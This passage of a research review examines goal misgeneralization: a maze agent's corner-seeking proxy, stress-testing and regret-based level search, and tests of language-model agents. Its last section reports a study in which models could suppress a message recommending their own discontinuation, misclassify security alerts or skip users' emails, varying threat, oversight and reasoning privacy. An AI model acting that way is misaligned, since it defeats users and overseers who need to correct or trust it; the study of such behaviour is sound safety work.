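For the paper, the researchers turned these impressions into 11 features. Ten were the distances between five pairs of landmarks, each measured both in a straight line and along the path through the maze. Some pairs used the top-right square and others the whole 5-by-5 region. The eleventh was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the bottom-left corner of the game grid.

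They then used logistic regression to predict whether the mouse would reach the cheese:

probability of reaching the cheese = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)))

Here the x's are the features and the b's are coefficients fitted to the data. A negative coefficient on a distance means the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese as that distance grows. The fitting method penalises large coefficients, so it tends to set unhelpful ones to zero. The researchers fitted the model on 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest.

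Always guessing "cheese" is right 71.4% of the time. Six of the features did better than that on their own:

| Feature | Accuracy on its own |
|---|---|
| Straight line from cheese to top-right region | 77.5% |
| Straight line from cheese to top-right square | 77.3% |
| Straight line from decision square to cheese | 76.1% |
| Path from decision square to cheese | 75.4% |
| Path from cheese to top-right region | 73.5% |
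| Path from cheese to top-right square | 73.2% |

The other five, including all four measures of the distance from the decision square to the corner, did slightly worse than always guessing "cheese".

The main model used three features: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, and both the path and straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese. It predicted the mouse's choice correctly 82.4% of the time, making about 38% fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". All three coefficients were negative. The mouse's choice therefore depends on the layout of the maze. Some of the remaining errors are probably unavoidable, because the policy samples its actions from the probabilities it assigns them.

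### Why straight-line distance is surprising

An agent that maximised its discounted return would value cheese by the number of steps needed to reach it, not by its straight-line distance. Cheese two squares away behind a wall might take 20 steps to reach, and the agent would value it as much as any other cheese 20 steps away.

Suppose the mouse assigned a fixed value to the cheese and another to the corner. With a discount of 0.999 per step, it would choose between them at the decision square by comparing

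value of cheese × 0.999^(steps to cheese) with value of corner × 0.999^(steps to corner)

The straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, which isn't part of this comparison, was the most useful of the three features. Without it, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 75.9%. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the mouse took a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another maze it would not take a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner. This is probably because cheese attracts the mouse more strongly in situations that resemble its training, where the cheese was always near the corner.

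The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is harder to interpret. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby makes the mouse more likely to pursue it, even when the path is long. One of them had proposed looking for this effect before the project began, so they didn't pick it out of the data afterwards. But the effect is small. Dropping this feature reduced accuracy only to 81.7%, and made no difference when the team repeated the comparison on a second batch of 10,000 runs.

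The evidence for path distance is stronger, although removing it also lowered accuracy only slightly, to 81.9%. The researchers compared two mazes with the same straight-line distances but different path lengths. The mouse was far less likely to pursue the cheese when the path was longer. Because the mazes are a matched pair, this comparison is better evidence of a cause than a regression coefficient is.

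### Features that overlap

Many of the features measure nearly the same thing, a problem called multicollinearity. If two features almost always rise and fall together, a regression can't reliably show which one matters, and may give one a large negative coefficient and the other an offsetting positive one.

The variance inflation factor measures how serious this is:

variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − R²)

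R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features can predict. Mini and colleagues treat a variance inflation factor above 4 as a warning sign. Among their six useful features, the straight-line distances from the cheese to the top-right square and to the top-right region both had factors of about 108. The other features could therefore predict about 99% of the variation in each, and the uncertainty in its coefficient was about ten times what it would have been without the overlap. The other four factors were between 5 and 8.

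The first analysis by Turner and colleagues shows how regression coefficients can mislead. They used four features and predicted the outcome correctly in 83.3% of mazes, compared with 69.1% for always guessing "cheese" in that sample. The fourth feature was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right region. Its coefficient was positive, so the mouse seemed more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner. The researchers had expected the opposite and said they were confused. The coefficient was negative when they used the feature alone, and a reader warned them that correlated features can produce coefficients with misleading signs. The positive sign is therefore weak evidence for explanations such as discounting making a distant corner less attractive.

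The researchers fitted a model with all six useful features on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept the three features whose coefficients never changed sign. Those coefficients also kept their signs across 200 random subsets of the six features. The model with all six was right 84.1% of the time, and leaving out the other three lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Adding any one of those three back improved accuracy slightly, but its coefficient then had the opposite sign from when it was the only feature, so the researchers didn't interpret it as a real influence.

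These checks are reasonable but not conclusive. The random splits reuse the same mazes, so a misleading pattern in those mazes could persist through all 2,000. The paper also lists a coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese that is negative in the three-feature model but positive in the six-feature model. Unless the positive sign is a misprint, this is hard to reconcile with the claim that the sign was stable. Mini and colleagues advise against relying on the sizes of the coefficients. Building more matched pairs of mazes that differ only in one distance, where the geometry allows it, would be a better way to test whether that distance matters.

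### Networks trained on larger regions

Langosco and colleagues trained this network as one of a series, to find out how much the cheese's position had to vary for an agent to learn the intended goal. They varied the size of the region where the cheese could appear, from a single square to 16 by 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they still used location as a proxy "until the region is quite large".

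Mini and colleagues fitted their three-feature model to 13 of these networks, using about 550 mazes for each. They left out the networks trained on the two smallest regions because those never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 region.

| Training region | Path, decision square to cheese | Straight line, decision square to cheese | Straight line, cheese to top-right square |
|---|---|---|---|
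| 3 × 3 | −0.681 | 0.000 | −1.935 |
| 4 × 4 | −0.276 | −0.476 | −1.438 |
| 5 × 5 | −0.348 | −0.745 | −1.278 |
| 6 × 6 | −1.606 | −0.324 | −1.361 |
| 7 × 7 | −1.087 | −0.208 | −1.670 |
| 8 × 8 | −0.759 | −0.606 | −1.833 |
| 9 × 9 | −0.933 | −0.112 | −1.943 |
| 10 × 10 | −1.051 | −0.040 | −2.075 |
| 11 × 11 | −1.102 | 0.000 | −1.212 |
| 12 × 12 | −0.860 | 0.000 | −1.732 |
| 13 × 13 | −1.002 | −0.045 | −2.286 |
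| 14 × 14 | −0.743 | 0.150 | −1.394 |
| 15 × 15 | −0.663 | −0.402 | −1.726 |

In every network, the mouse is less likely to get cheese that is a long walk away or far from the corner. The effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is less consistent. Its coefficient is zero for three networks and positive for one, and the effect is strongest in the 5-by-5 network that the team studied most closely. This surprising effect may therefore be partly a peculiarity of that network.

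The individual coefficients are also imprecise. The same 5-by-5 network's coefficient for this distance was −0.516 in the larger sample and −0.745 here.

### Mazes where the mouse went somewhere else

The mouse sometimes goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. The regression records only whether the mouse reached the cheese, so it counts these runs the same as runs that end in the corner.

Turner and colleagues expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first dismissed the mazes that didn't fit as exceptions, which they later called a mistake. They still think the agent has some kind of top-right goal, but they concluded that its goals are "richer" than going to the cheese and going to the top right. People who made predictions about the network also expected it to have more than a single wrong goal.

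The network has no memory, so the researchers could look for such exceptions by placing the mouse on any open square and reading the probabilities of its next move. They drew an arrow on each square to show where the mouse tends to go from there. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of moving right minus that of moving left, and its vertical part is the probability of moving up minus that of moving down. In one maze, the arrows led towards the bottom right instead of the top-right corner.

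With a map like this, the tester doesn't have to name a destination beforehand, although somebody still has to notice the unexpected ones. The map also shows how the agent's choice varies with position, which an average over positions can hide. If Brown and Young had scored objects for an agent like this mouse, the score for cheese would have depended heavily on where the cheese was.

### Looking for the cheese inside the network

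Mini and colleagues also checked whether the network used the cheese's location internally. About halfway through, the network turns the image of the maze into 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each 16 by 16. They looked through these channels and found 11 with high values at the place corresponding to the cheese. When they moved the cheese, the high values moved too.

To test whether these channels affected the mouse's choice, the researchers ran the network on a second maze, copied the values of the 11 channels and substituted them into a run on the original maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, this should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should make the mouse behave as if the cheese had moved when it is in a different place.

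Across 200 mazes, the mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the choice mainly through the cheese's location, but the changes that occurred when the location was the same suggest that they also carry some other information.

The examples also fit the regression. When the substituted channels put the cheese near the top-right corner, the mouse went there, but when they put it far from the corner, the mouse usually ignored it and went towards the top right. The mouse can therefore ignore distant cheese even when these channels indicate where it is.

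Another measure gave weaker support. The researchers averaged the change in the probabilities of the mouse's moves over every open square in 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, as expected, but the difference was small. An average over all squares may understate the effect, because a large change at the decision square barely changes the average if the mouse's moves elsewhere stay the same.

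The researchers could also steer the mouse by changing a single number in one channel, which often sent it to the corresponding part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese's location. All these methods worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner.

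A reader asked why the team described one of these channels as part of the mouse's motivation when it might only represent a belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that they use "motivation" for all the computations that draw the mouse to the cheese, so changing where the network represents the cheese counts as changing part of its motivation. On either reading, the experiment shows that the location of the cheese affects the choice, but it doesn't show how the network weighs the cheese against the corner.

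### Would slightly different training remove the pattern?

Another reader objected that the mouse's mixed behaviour might result from an artificially narrow training set-up. The reader predicted that if the cheese had also appeared at the bottom right in training, or on 25 squares scattered around the maze, the mouse would have learned to find it almost every time. If the reader is right, the regression describes an unusual agent that had only partly learned the intended goal.

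A member of the team replied that many slight changes would not have this effect. Networks trained on other regions were also attracted to nearby cheese, and even the 15-by-15 network sometimes went to the corner, although a region that size covers many of the smaller mazes entirely. But the team member agreed that scattering the cheese had a good chance of producing something closer to a consistent cheese-seeker.

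Enlarging the region still leaves the cheese towards the top right in large mazes, so heading that way remains useful, whereas scattering the cheese makes the corner a poor guide to its location. The results from the larger regions are therefore good evidence that the pattern persists under some changes to training, but they don't refute the reader's prediction. Neither side reported running the experiment with scattered cheese.

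Other experiments partly support the objection. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a maze similar to the mouse's, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training still produced corner-seeking agents until the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of levels. When the proxy was a dish instead of a corner, about 1% was enough. A fairly small change to training can therefore be enough, but the amount needed varies between environments.

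## Searching for revealing levels by algorithm

Nobody can test an agent in every possible level. Even the small 13-by-13 mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built allow about 5 × 10^54 combinations of walls, mouse position and cheese position. An algorithm can search a space like this for levels that expose a wrong goal, but it needs a score to rank them by. The score can measure how closely the agent's behaviour matches a suspected proxy or, if the investigators don't have a particular proxy in mind, how far the agent falls short of the best possible return.

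### The most likely path to an event

Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding failures in systems such as driverless cars and aircraft software. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe it as a search for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a specified event. A disturbance is anything random in the environment, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next step. If x_t is the disturbance at step t, s_t is the state of the simulation and E is the set of states that count as the event, the problem is to

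maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}), with s_T in E

They look for likely failures because almost any system will fail if conditions are bad enough. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, but you would learn little from that crash about how well your own car drives.

A program trained by reinforcement learning chooses the disturbances while the system under test reacts to them. Its reward has three parts:

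- log p(x_t | s_t) at each ordinary step
- a bonus if the run ends in the event
- a penalty of d if the run ends without the event, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely run that ends in the event has the highest total. Suppose one collision requires ten disturbances with a probability of 0.5 each, and another requires nine with a probability of 0.9 each and one with a probability of 0.01. The logarithms of the probabilities add up to −6.9 for the first collision and −5.6 for the second. The second ranks higher because it is about four times as likely.

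Lee and colleagues note that the event "can be arbitrarily defined", so investigators could define it using a suspected proxy instead of a crash. For the corner-seeking mouse, the event could be "the mouse is in the corner, and cheese that it could have reached is still in the maze". The miss distance could be the number of steps from the mouse's final square to the corner.

Nothing in the maze changes at random after the start, so the only disturbance is the choice of level. The search looks for the most probable level in which the mouse goes to the corner and leaves the cheese. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' generator, each square has a 25% chance of being a wall, so each extra wall makes a level a third as likely. The search would therefore favour nearly empty mazes. These are good tests in one respect, because a mouse is unlikely to miss cheese in the open for lack of skill. But a typical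 maze has about 40 walls, so a nearly empty one might be unfamiliar to the mouse. It may be better to search only among levels with a normal number of walls.

Many policies choose their actions partly at random, so investigators also have to keep the search from selecting runs in which the agent failed by chance. When a simulator's internal state is hidden, Lee and colleagues let the search choose the seeds for all the simulator's random numbers. If those seeds also determine the agent's choices, the search might find a run in which a cheese-seeking mouse wandered into the corner through a series of improbable moves. Giving the agent a separate seed that the search can't change would prevent this.

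Even then, a search through many levels will turn up accidents. If a cheese-seeking mouse ends up in the corner in one level out of 1,000, a search of 10,000 levels will find about ten such cases. Investigators should therefore run the agent several more times in any level the search finds, and in others like it.

Lee and colleagues also describe a differential version, which runs two systems in parallel and looks for an event that happens to one but not the other. They designed it to compare a new version of a system with an older one. In a proxy test, the second system could be a mouse trained with cheese in random places. If the second mouse gets the cheese in a level where the first mouse goes to the corner, the level must be solvable.

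A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds the event. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, warn that the method needs accurate models of everything else in the simulation. It can also get stuck on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

### Guiding the search with human labels, or with nothing

Without a miss distance, every run that ends without the event gets the same penalty. The search's only other guidance is the log-probabilities, which favour ordinary conditions and may lead it away from failures.

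Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, used human judgement as a guide. They tested a neural network that drives a simulated car on a three-lane highway, while the search controlled the eight nearest cars. People labelled moments from earlier runs as dangerous or safe, and the researchers trained a classifier on these labels. The search's reward at each ordinary step was

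(1 − σ²)βμ + σ²h

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the classifier's estimates of the probability of danger, h is a simple measure based on the distance to the car ahead, and β puts the two measures on a similar scale. When the classifier is uncertain, σ² is larger and h gets more weight.

The researchers compared this with a search guided only by h. They judged the resulting failures by a separate set of mathematical rules for safe driving. The median share of unsafe moments in a failed run rose from 21% to 32% in one of two starting situations, and the share also tended to rise in the other.

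They tried a third guide, the driving network's value estimates, and found only a slight improvement. This version treats a moment as critical if the best action has a much higher estimated value than the average one. A moment with other cars on both sides counts as critical even if the car is driving safely, because changing lanes would cause a crash. A moment when the car will crash whatever it does may not count.

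Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, tested whether a search could succeed with no such guide. A simulated car approached a crosswalk, and the search controlled a pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. They ran three search methods for 100 iterations each:

| Scenario | Guide | Deep reinforcement learning | Tree search | Go-explore |
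|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 50 steps | Distance between car and pedestrian | Found the likeliest collisions | Found collisions | Found the least likely collisions |
| Medium, 50 steps | None | Found none | Found the likeliest collisions | Found collisions |
| Hard, 100 steps | None | Found none | Found none | Found collisions |

The hard scenario was the same as the medium one, except that each step was half as long. Go-explore keeps a record of the points it has reached. It picks one, usually promising or rarely visited, repeats the actions that led there, and then explores at random. This lets it build a long, unusual sequence in stages. The researchers then started a second search from each collision, which always found a more likely collision.

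These results don't show whether human labels or go-explore work better, because the driving tasks and the measures were different. Du and Driggs-Campbell measured how dangerous the failures were, while Koren and Kochenderfer measured whether the search found any failures and how likely those failures were.

A tester who suspects that a mouse seeks the corner probably needs neither labels nor Go-Explore, since the distance to the corner is an obvious guide for the search. Labels could help with a proxy that people can recognise but can't easily express as a formula, such as following another player. But the search would then tend to find more of what the labellers already recognise. Go-Explore avoids this bias, but someone still has to define the event to search for.

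### Regret as the target

Defining the event as "the mouse doesn't get the cheese" would be the simplest way to avoid naming a proxy, but the search would then find impossible levels. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' generators, about 18% of the mazes with cheese in the corner and 7% of those with cheese in a random place have no path to the cheese.

The researchers confirmed this problem by training agents on the levels where the agents got the lowest return. With most training mixes, about 80% of the levels the search selected were impossible. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels, probably because they hardly ever received a reward.

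Regret avoids the problem because it compares the agent with the best possible policy:

G^R(π; θ) = max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ)

An impossible level has a regret of 0. A level has high regret if the agent could have done much better, whether it went to the corner, pursued a proxy that nobody thought of or got lost. Computing this measure requires only the intended goal R, whereas maximin Bayesian regret requires a list of candidate goals.

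### The two theorems

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training for a high average return can leave a proxy goal in place, but training for low worst-case regret can't, provided that pursuing the proxy lowers the return enough. In their set-up, a share α of the training levels are C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. After training, the agent faces a mix with a larger share β of C-distinguishing levels. Returns run from 0 to 1, and training stops once the policy is within ε of the best possible result.

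Write Λ_train and Λ_deploy for the two mixes, and V^R(π; Λ) for the average return over a mix. Their first theorem says that if α ≤ ε, some policy π satisfies all three of these conditions:

V^R(π; Λ_train) ≥ max_π′ V^R(π′; Λ_train) − ε

V^R̃(π; Λ_deploy) = max_π′ V^R̃(π′; Λ_deploy)

V^R(π; Λ_deploy) < max_π′ V^R(π′; Λ_deploy) − βC

The policy does well enough in training to be an acceptable result, but after training it pursues the proxy perfectly and does badly on the intended goal. For example, if α is 0.001, ε is 0.01, β is 0.9 and C is 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.001 in training and more than 0.45 on the new levels. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, not that training will produce it.

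The second theorem is about minimising the maximum expected regret. For each policy, imagine an adversary that picks the mix of levels where the policy's average regret is highest. Training then looks for a policy that keeps this worst case as low as possible, to within ε:

max_Λ G^R(π; Λ) ≤ min_π′ max_Λ G^R(π′; Λ) + ε

Any policy that meets this condition also satisfies

V^R(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max_π′ V^R(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε

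The policy can see the whole level, so at least one policy plays every level perfectly, and the minimum on the right-hand side of the first inequality is 0. The trained policy's average regret is therefore at most ε on every mix, including the new one.

This result holds for any proxy and any share of distinguishing levels. A rare distinguishing level barely affects the average return, but it can determine the maximum regret by itself. Even if the adversary is imperfect, the policy falls short by at most ε + η as long as the adversary always finds a mix of levels whose regret is within η of the highest.

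The guarantee can be weaker if the agent sees only part of the level. Suppose two mazes look identical from the starting position, but the cheese is on the left in one and on the right in the other. No policy can do perfectly in both, so the minimum worst-case regret is above 0. Training then creates no pressure to reduce regret in other levels below that minimum.

The same reasoning applies to testing a finished agent. If the agent's regret is at most ε on every level in the parameter space, its return is within ε of the best possible on any mix of those levels, whatever its goal is. It could still have a proxy goal that reduces its return very little, like the mouse that visits the corner and then goes to the cheese.

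### How the search works

Checking every level is impossible, so practical methods only approximate the adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used two such methods, each keeping a buffer of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret.

Robust prioritized level replay, which Jiang and colleagues developed, chooses at random between two steps:

1. **Generate.** Draw new levels from the training generator, let the agent play them without learning, and estimate its regret. Put a level in the buffer if its regret is high enough to displace one already there.
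2. **Replay.** Draw levels from the buffer, favouring those with the highest regret. Train the agent on them and update the estimates.

On average, the algorithm generates new levels twice as often as it replays old ones. As the agent gets better at a level, its regret there falls and other levels take its place.

ACCEL, a method from Parker-Holder and colleagues, adds a third step after each replay:

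3. **Edit.** Make 12 small random changes to each replayed level, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. Estimate the agent's regret in the new version and keep it if the regret is high.

In the main experiments, the edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. In the corner maze, for example, they never moved the cheese. But once the buffer contained a level with displaced cheese, ACCEL could produce many variants of it.

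This is a big advantage when such levels are rare. In ordinary training, 200 million steps amount to about 6,100 rounds with 256 games in parallel. If each game gets a new level every round, the agent plays about 1.6 million levels. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, the agent sees only about 16 of them.

Both methods have to estimate regret. The agent's current return is easy to measure, but the best possible return is harder to find. The researchers compared two estimators:

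- The max-latest estimator uses the highest return that the agent has ever achieved in that level. It works in any game.
- The oracle-latest estimator uses a program that knows the rules and calculates the best return exactly. In the cheese mazes, this is 0.999^(d−1), where d is the length of the shortest path to the cheese.

Suppose the cheese is 20 steps away, so the best possible return is 0.981. The table gives both estimates for three mice, assuming the one lucky run took the shortest path.

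| What the mouse has done in this level | Current average return | Highest return so far | Max-latest estimate | Oracle-latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reached the cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.981 |
| Reached it by luck once in 20 runs | 0.049 | 0.981 | 0.932 | 0.932 |
| Always goes straight to it | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0 | 0 |

The max-latest estimator gives the same result for a mouse that always fails as for one that always succeeds, so it works only if the agent sometimes reaches the intended goal by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a separately trained policy could provide a better estimate of the highest return, much as the second system does in differential stress testing.

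### Results in the three grid worlds

The researchers trained agents in Cheese in the Corner, Cheese on a Dish, and Keys and Chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.00001 to 0.1, and also tried 0 and 1. They then measured each agent's return in 256 distinguishing levels.

Ordinary training needed a share of about 10% in Keys and Chests and the corner maze, but 1% for the dish. The regret-based methods usually succeeded at much lower shares. In the corner maze, all of them prevented the problem at 1%, and some at lower shares. The best combination, ACCEL with the oracle-latest estimator, worked well in all three environments at every share above zero, including 0.00001. Level replay with the max-latest estimator was generally the least robust of the regret-based combinations.

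The levels the methods selected support the explanation in the second theorem. In nearly every case, distinguishing levels made up a larger share of the agents' training than of the generator's output. Their share of training fell as they became rarer in the generator's output, which explains why most of the methods eventually failed.

Regret-based training took about twice as long as ordinary training, so the extra computation might explain part of its advantage. To check, the researchers extended ordinary training on Cheese on a Dish from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. At a share of 0.1%, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish. At lower shares, they still did worse than most regret-based agents did after 200 million steps, so the extra computation probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

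Another experiment varied how many copies of the dish's position the mouse received as input. Extra copies made ordinary training much more likely to produce dish-seeking mice, but hardly affected how often the regret-based methods selected distinguishing levels. This suggests that the search can still find revealing levels when an agent is strongly biased towards a proxy.

The main failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels have only three chests, so an agent rarely gets a high return in them by luck. Its highest return so far is then well below the best possible, and the level appears to have little regret. For example, if an agent usually opens one chest and has never opened more in a level where it could open three, its estimated regret is close to 0, although its true regret is about 2. This error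 affected level replay less, and the researchers suggest that ACCEL's greater flexibility made it more vulnerable to bad estimates.

Maps of the agents' returns in the 122 levels that differ only in the cheese's position also show that better search methods and larger shares of distinguishing levels generally led to success in more positions. Some of the mapped agents still failed in some positions, so the methods had not reached the low worst-case regret that the theorem requires. Each map covers only one of the eight agents trained in the same way, and the other seven might have failed in different positions.

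All of these experiments used the search to train agents. To test a finished agent, investigators could generate and edit levels but skip the training. The agent's regret would then never fall, so if the agent always went to the corner, the buffer could fill with thousands of levels that exposed the same proxy, leaving no room for levels that exposed a rarer one. The investigators would probably need to limit how many similar levels the buffer could hold.

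### Moving the coin during training

Two CoinRun experiments got similar results without a search by varying the coin's position in training. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved Langosco and colleagues' agents. That would be about 2,000 levels in their usual set of 100,000. Larger shares helped more. The researchers didn't try smaller shares above zero, so the minimum share needed in CoinRun is unknown.

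Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every level, but over a smaller range. Agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. But agents that always trained with the coin at the far end scored almost the same on displaced coins whether or not the coins were visible, so they were evidently collecting them by accident.

Surprisingly, such a narrow range was enough, even though the mouse trained with cheese in a 5-by-5 region still often ignored cheese elsewhere. One possible reason is that a coin in CoinRun is usually close to the agent's path to the right, so an agent that goes for nearby coins will collect most of them. The cheese in a maze may be down a long side passage.

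Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a related test in which a small share of training levels had the cheese in a region around the corner, but not necessarily in the corner itself. They then tested the mice with cheese anywhere in the maze. Ordinary training failed for every region size they tried, while the regret-based methods sometimes succeeded. So a search can make better use of a few imperfect examples, though not reliably.

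### What the search depends on

A regret search requires the designers' reward to be correct in the levels it finds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume this, but acknowledge that designers may get the reward wrong in unusual cases. Suppose CoinRun's designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the end wall, because the coin was always next to it. An agent that ran past a displaced coin to the wall would have zero regret, so the search would miss the levels the designers needed to see.

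High regret also doesn't identify the agent's goal, so investigators still have to watch the runs and calculate proxy returns. If the search finds hundreds of levels in which the mouse ends up in the corner, "go to the corner" becomes an obvious candidate for the goal, even if nobody had thought of it before. Investigators should then test that hypothesis on new levels, because some of the original levels may be in the buffer only because the mouse was unlucky there.

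The most serious limit is that these methods can find a revealing level only if the generator or the edits can produce one. When the training share was zero, level replay never encountered a distinguishing level, and the agents learned the proxy. ACCEL failed in the same way with its usual edits. When edits could put the cheese anywhere, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and prevented agents from learning the proxy even at a share of zero, with either estimator.

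The type of edit mattered at other shares too. In one version, the last edit placed the cheese according to the generator's original odds. This version did worse than the usual one, probably because most copies of a revealing level ended up with the cheese back in the corner.

To allow such edits, investigators don't have to suspect that the agent is heading for the corner, but they do have to make the cheese's position a parameter that can change. They would also have to let the search vary whether a CoinRun level ends in a solid wall, or whether there is a pandemic in Shah and colleagues' scheduling assistant example.

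## Running the test on language-model agents

An assistant like the one in Shah and colleagues' pandemic example reads instructions, emails and documents, and acts by writing replies or calling tools, which are programs that, for example, send a message or search a file. To vary its environment, testers can rewrite a sentence, grant or remove a permission, or make the consequences of its actions more serious.

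Listing the features an agent may have latched onto is harder for a language model than for an agent trained in a game. Anyone can look through CoinRun's training levels for features that coincide with the reward, but language models learn from vast amounts of text and then go through further stages of training that outsiders mostly can't inspect. Testers therefore tend to start from a theory about what might influence the model.

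Scoring is also harder. Testers can't measure regret, because nobody can calculate the best possible reply to an awkward email. They usually define an unwanted behaviour and count how often it occurs, often using a second language model as the judge. The judge's mistakes matter most when the behaviour is rare. If an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, and the judge catches all of these but also wrongly flags 2% of the other runs, about two thirds of the flagged runs are false alarms.

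### A key with no door

Arghal and colleagues avoided most of these problems by putting a language model in a maze, where they could calculate the best moves. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, a text map of the whole grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. They first checked that the layout didn't bias the agent, and found that reflecting, rotating or transposing the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to its performance.

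In the next test, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent collected the key and got through the door in all 100 runs. Another version had no door, so the key was useless. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. Its suboptimal moves took it closer to the key 75% of the time.

We need a baseline rate to interpret the 17%, because the agent might sometimes cross the key's square on its way to the goal. We also need one for the 75%, because a random move often leads towards any given square.

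A third version, which is easier to interpret, used a grid with two equally short routes to the goal and a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. An agent with no preference between the routes would pick it up about half the time, and with roughly 100 runs the difference is probably not due to chance. On matched grids without the key, the agent reached the goal slightly more often (75.5% of runs, compared with 71.4% with it), but a four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

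These results show that a useless object can attract the agent, but they are weak evidence of a learned proxy goal. The keys in Langosco and colleagues' mazes helped their agent earn reward in training, whereas nobody has identified the training that would have taught GPT-OSS-20B to value keys. The prompt explained the key and door symbols, and the agent may have taken this as a hint that the key mattered. Testers could check this by leaving out the explanation or by replacing the key with an object that has no usual purpose.

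### Twelve factors in eleven environments

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in settings closer to office work. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. They tested 23 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken.

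The researchers built 11 environments from six basic scenarios. Each gives the model an opportunity for what they call unsanctioned behaviour, meaning that it acts on its own against norms or human intentions. In one, an assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. In others, a spam filter could misclassify a security alert, or an email assistant could fail to send a message its user had asked for. GPT-5 judged the runs, using a specific description of the behaviour to look for in each environment.

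The researchers varied 12 factors. They called six strategic because, according to a well-known theory of how intelligent agents pursue goals, these should affect whether misbehaving would help the model achieve its goals.

| Factor | Group | What varied | Effect on unsanctioned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | Strategic | Whether the prompt gave the model a goal | Among the largest |
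| Goal conflict | Strategic | Whether people's aims clashed with the model's goal | Among the largest |
| Threat | Strategic | Replacement, a milder or indirect threat, or none | Direction less consistent |
| Oversight | Strategic | Whether a person would review the model's actions | Seldom large |
| Efficacy | Strategic | Whether misbehaving would achieve anything | Small |
| Reasoning privacy | Strategic | Who could supposedly read the model's reasoning | Direction less consistent |
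| Warning against misalignment | Non-strategic | From encouraging creativity to a detailed warning | Among the largest |
| Independence | Non-strategic | From acting alone to consulting people | Among the largest |
| Reasoning instruction | Non-strategic | How to think about the task | Mostly as expected |
| Filler | Non-strategic | How much irrelevant material there was | Differed between developers |
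| Date | Non-strategic | Eight dates from July 2024 to April 2026 | No consistent direction |
| Reasoning label | Non-strategic | The label marking off the model's reasoning | Very small |

In each run, Järviniemi and colleagues set every factor independently at random rather than building matched pairs, then used statistics to separate the factors' effects. The factors allow about 7.4 million combinations, and the team collected 628,653 runs. Randomizing let them estimate each factor's average effect across many settings of the others, which they couldn't do with a single matched pair.

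They fitted a logistic regression, the same kind of model that Mini and colleagues used to predict the mouse's choices:

odds of unsanctioned behaviour = e^(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b sets the base rate for a particular model and environment, and each c depends on the value of one factor. The factors' effects multiply the odds. A 10% rate means odds of 1 to 9, so a factor that doubles the odds raises the rate to about 18%, and two such factors together raise it to about 31%. Bayesian fitting started from a broad prior for every coefficient and produced an estimate with a 95% interval.

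Of the strategic factors, stating a goal in the prompt and setting up a goal conflict had the most consistent effects on unsanctioned behaviour. The researchers fitted a separate regression for each of the 253 combinations of model and environment. In 92% of the cases where either factor had a clear effect, it increased unsanctioned behaviour, as they had expected.

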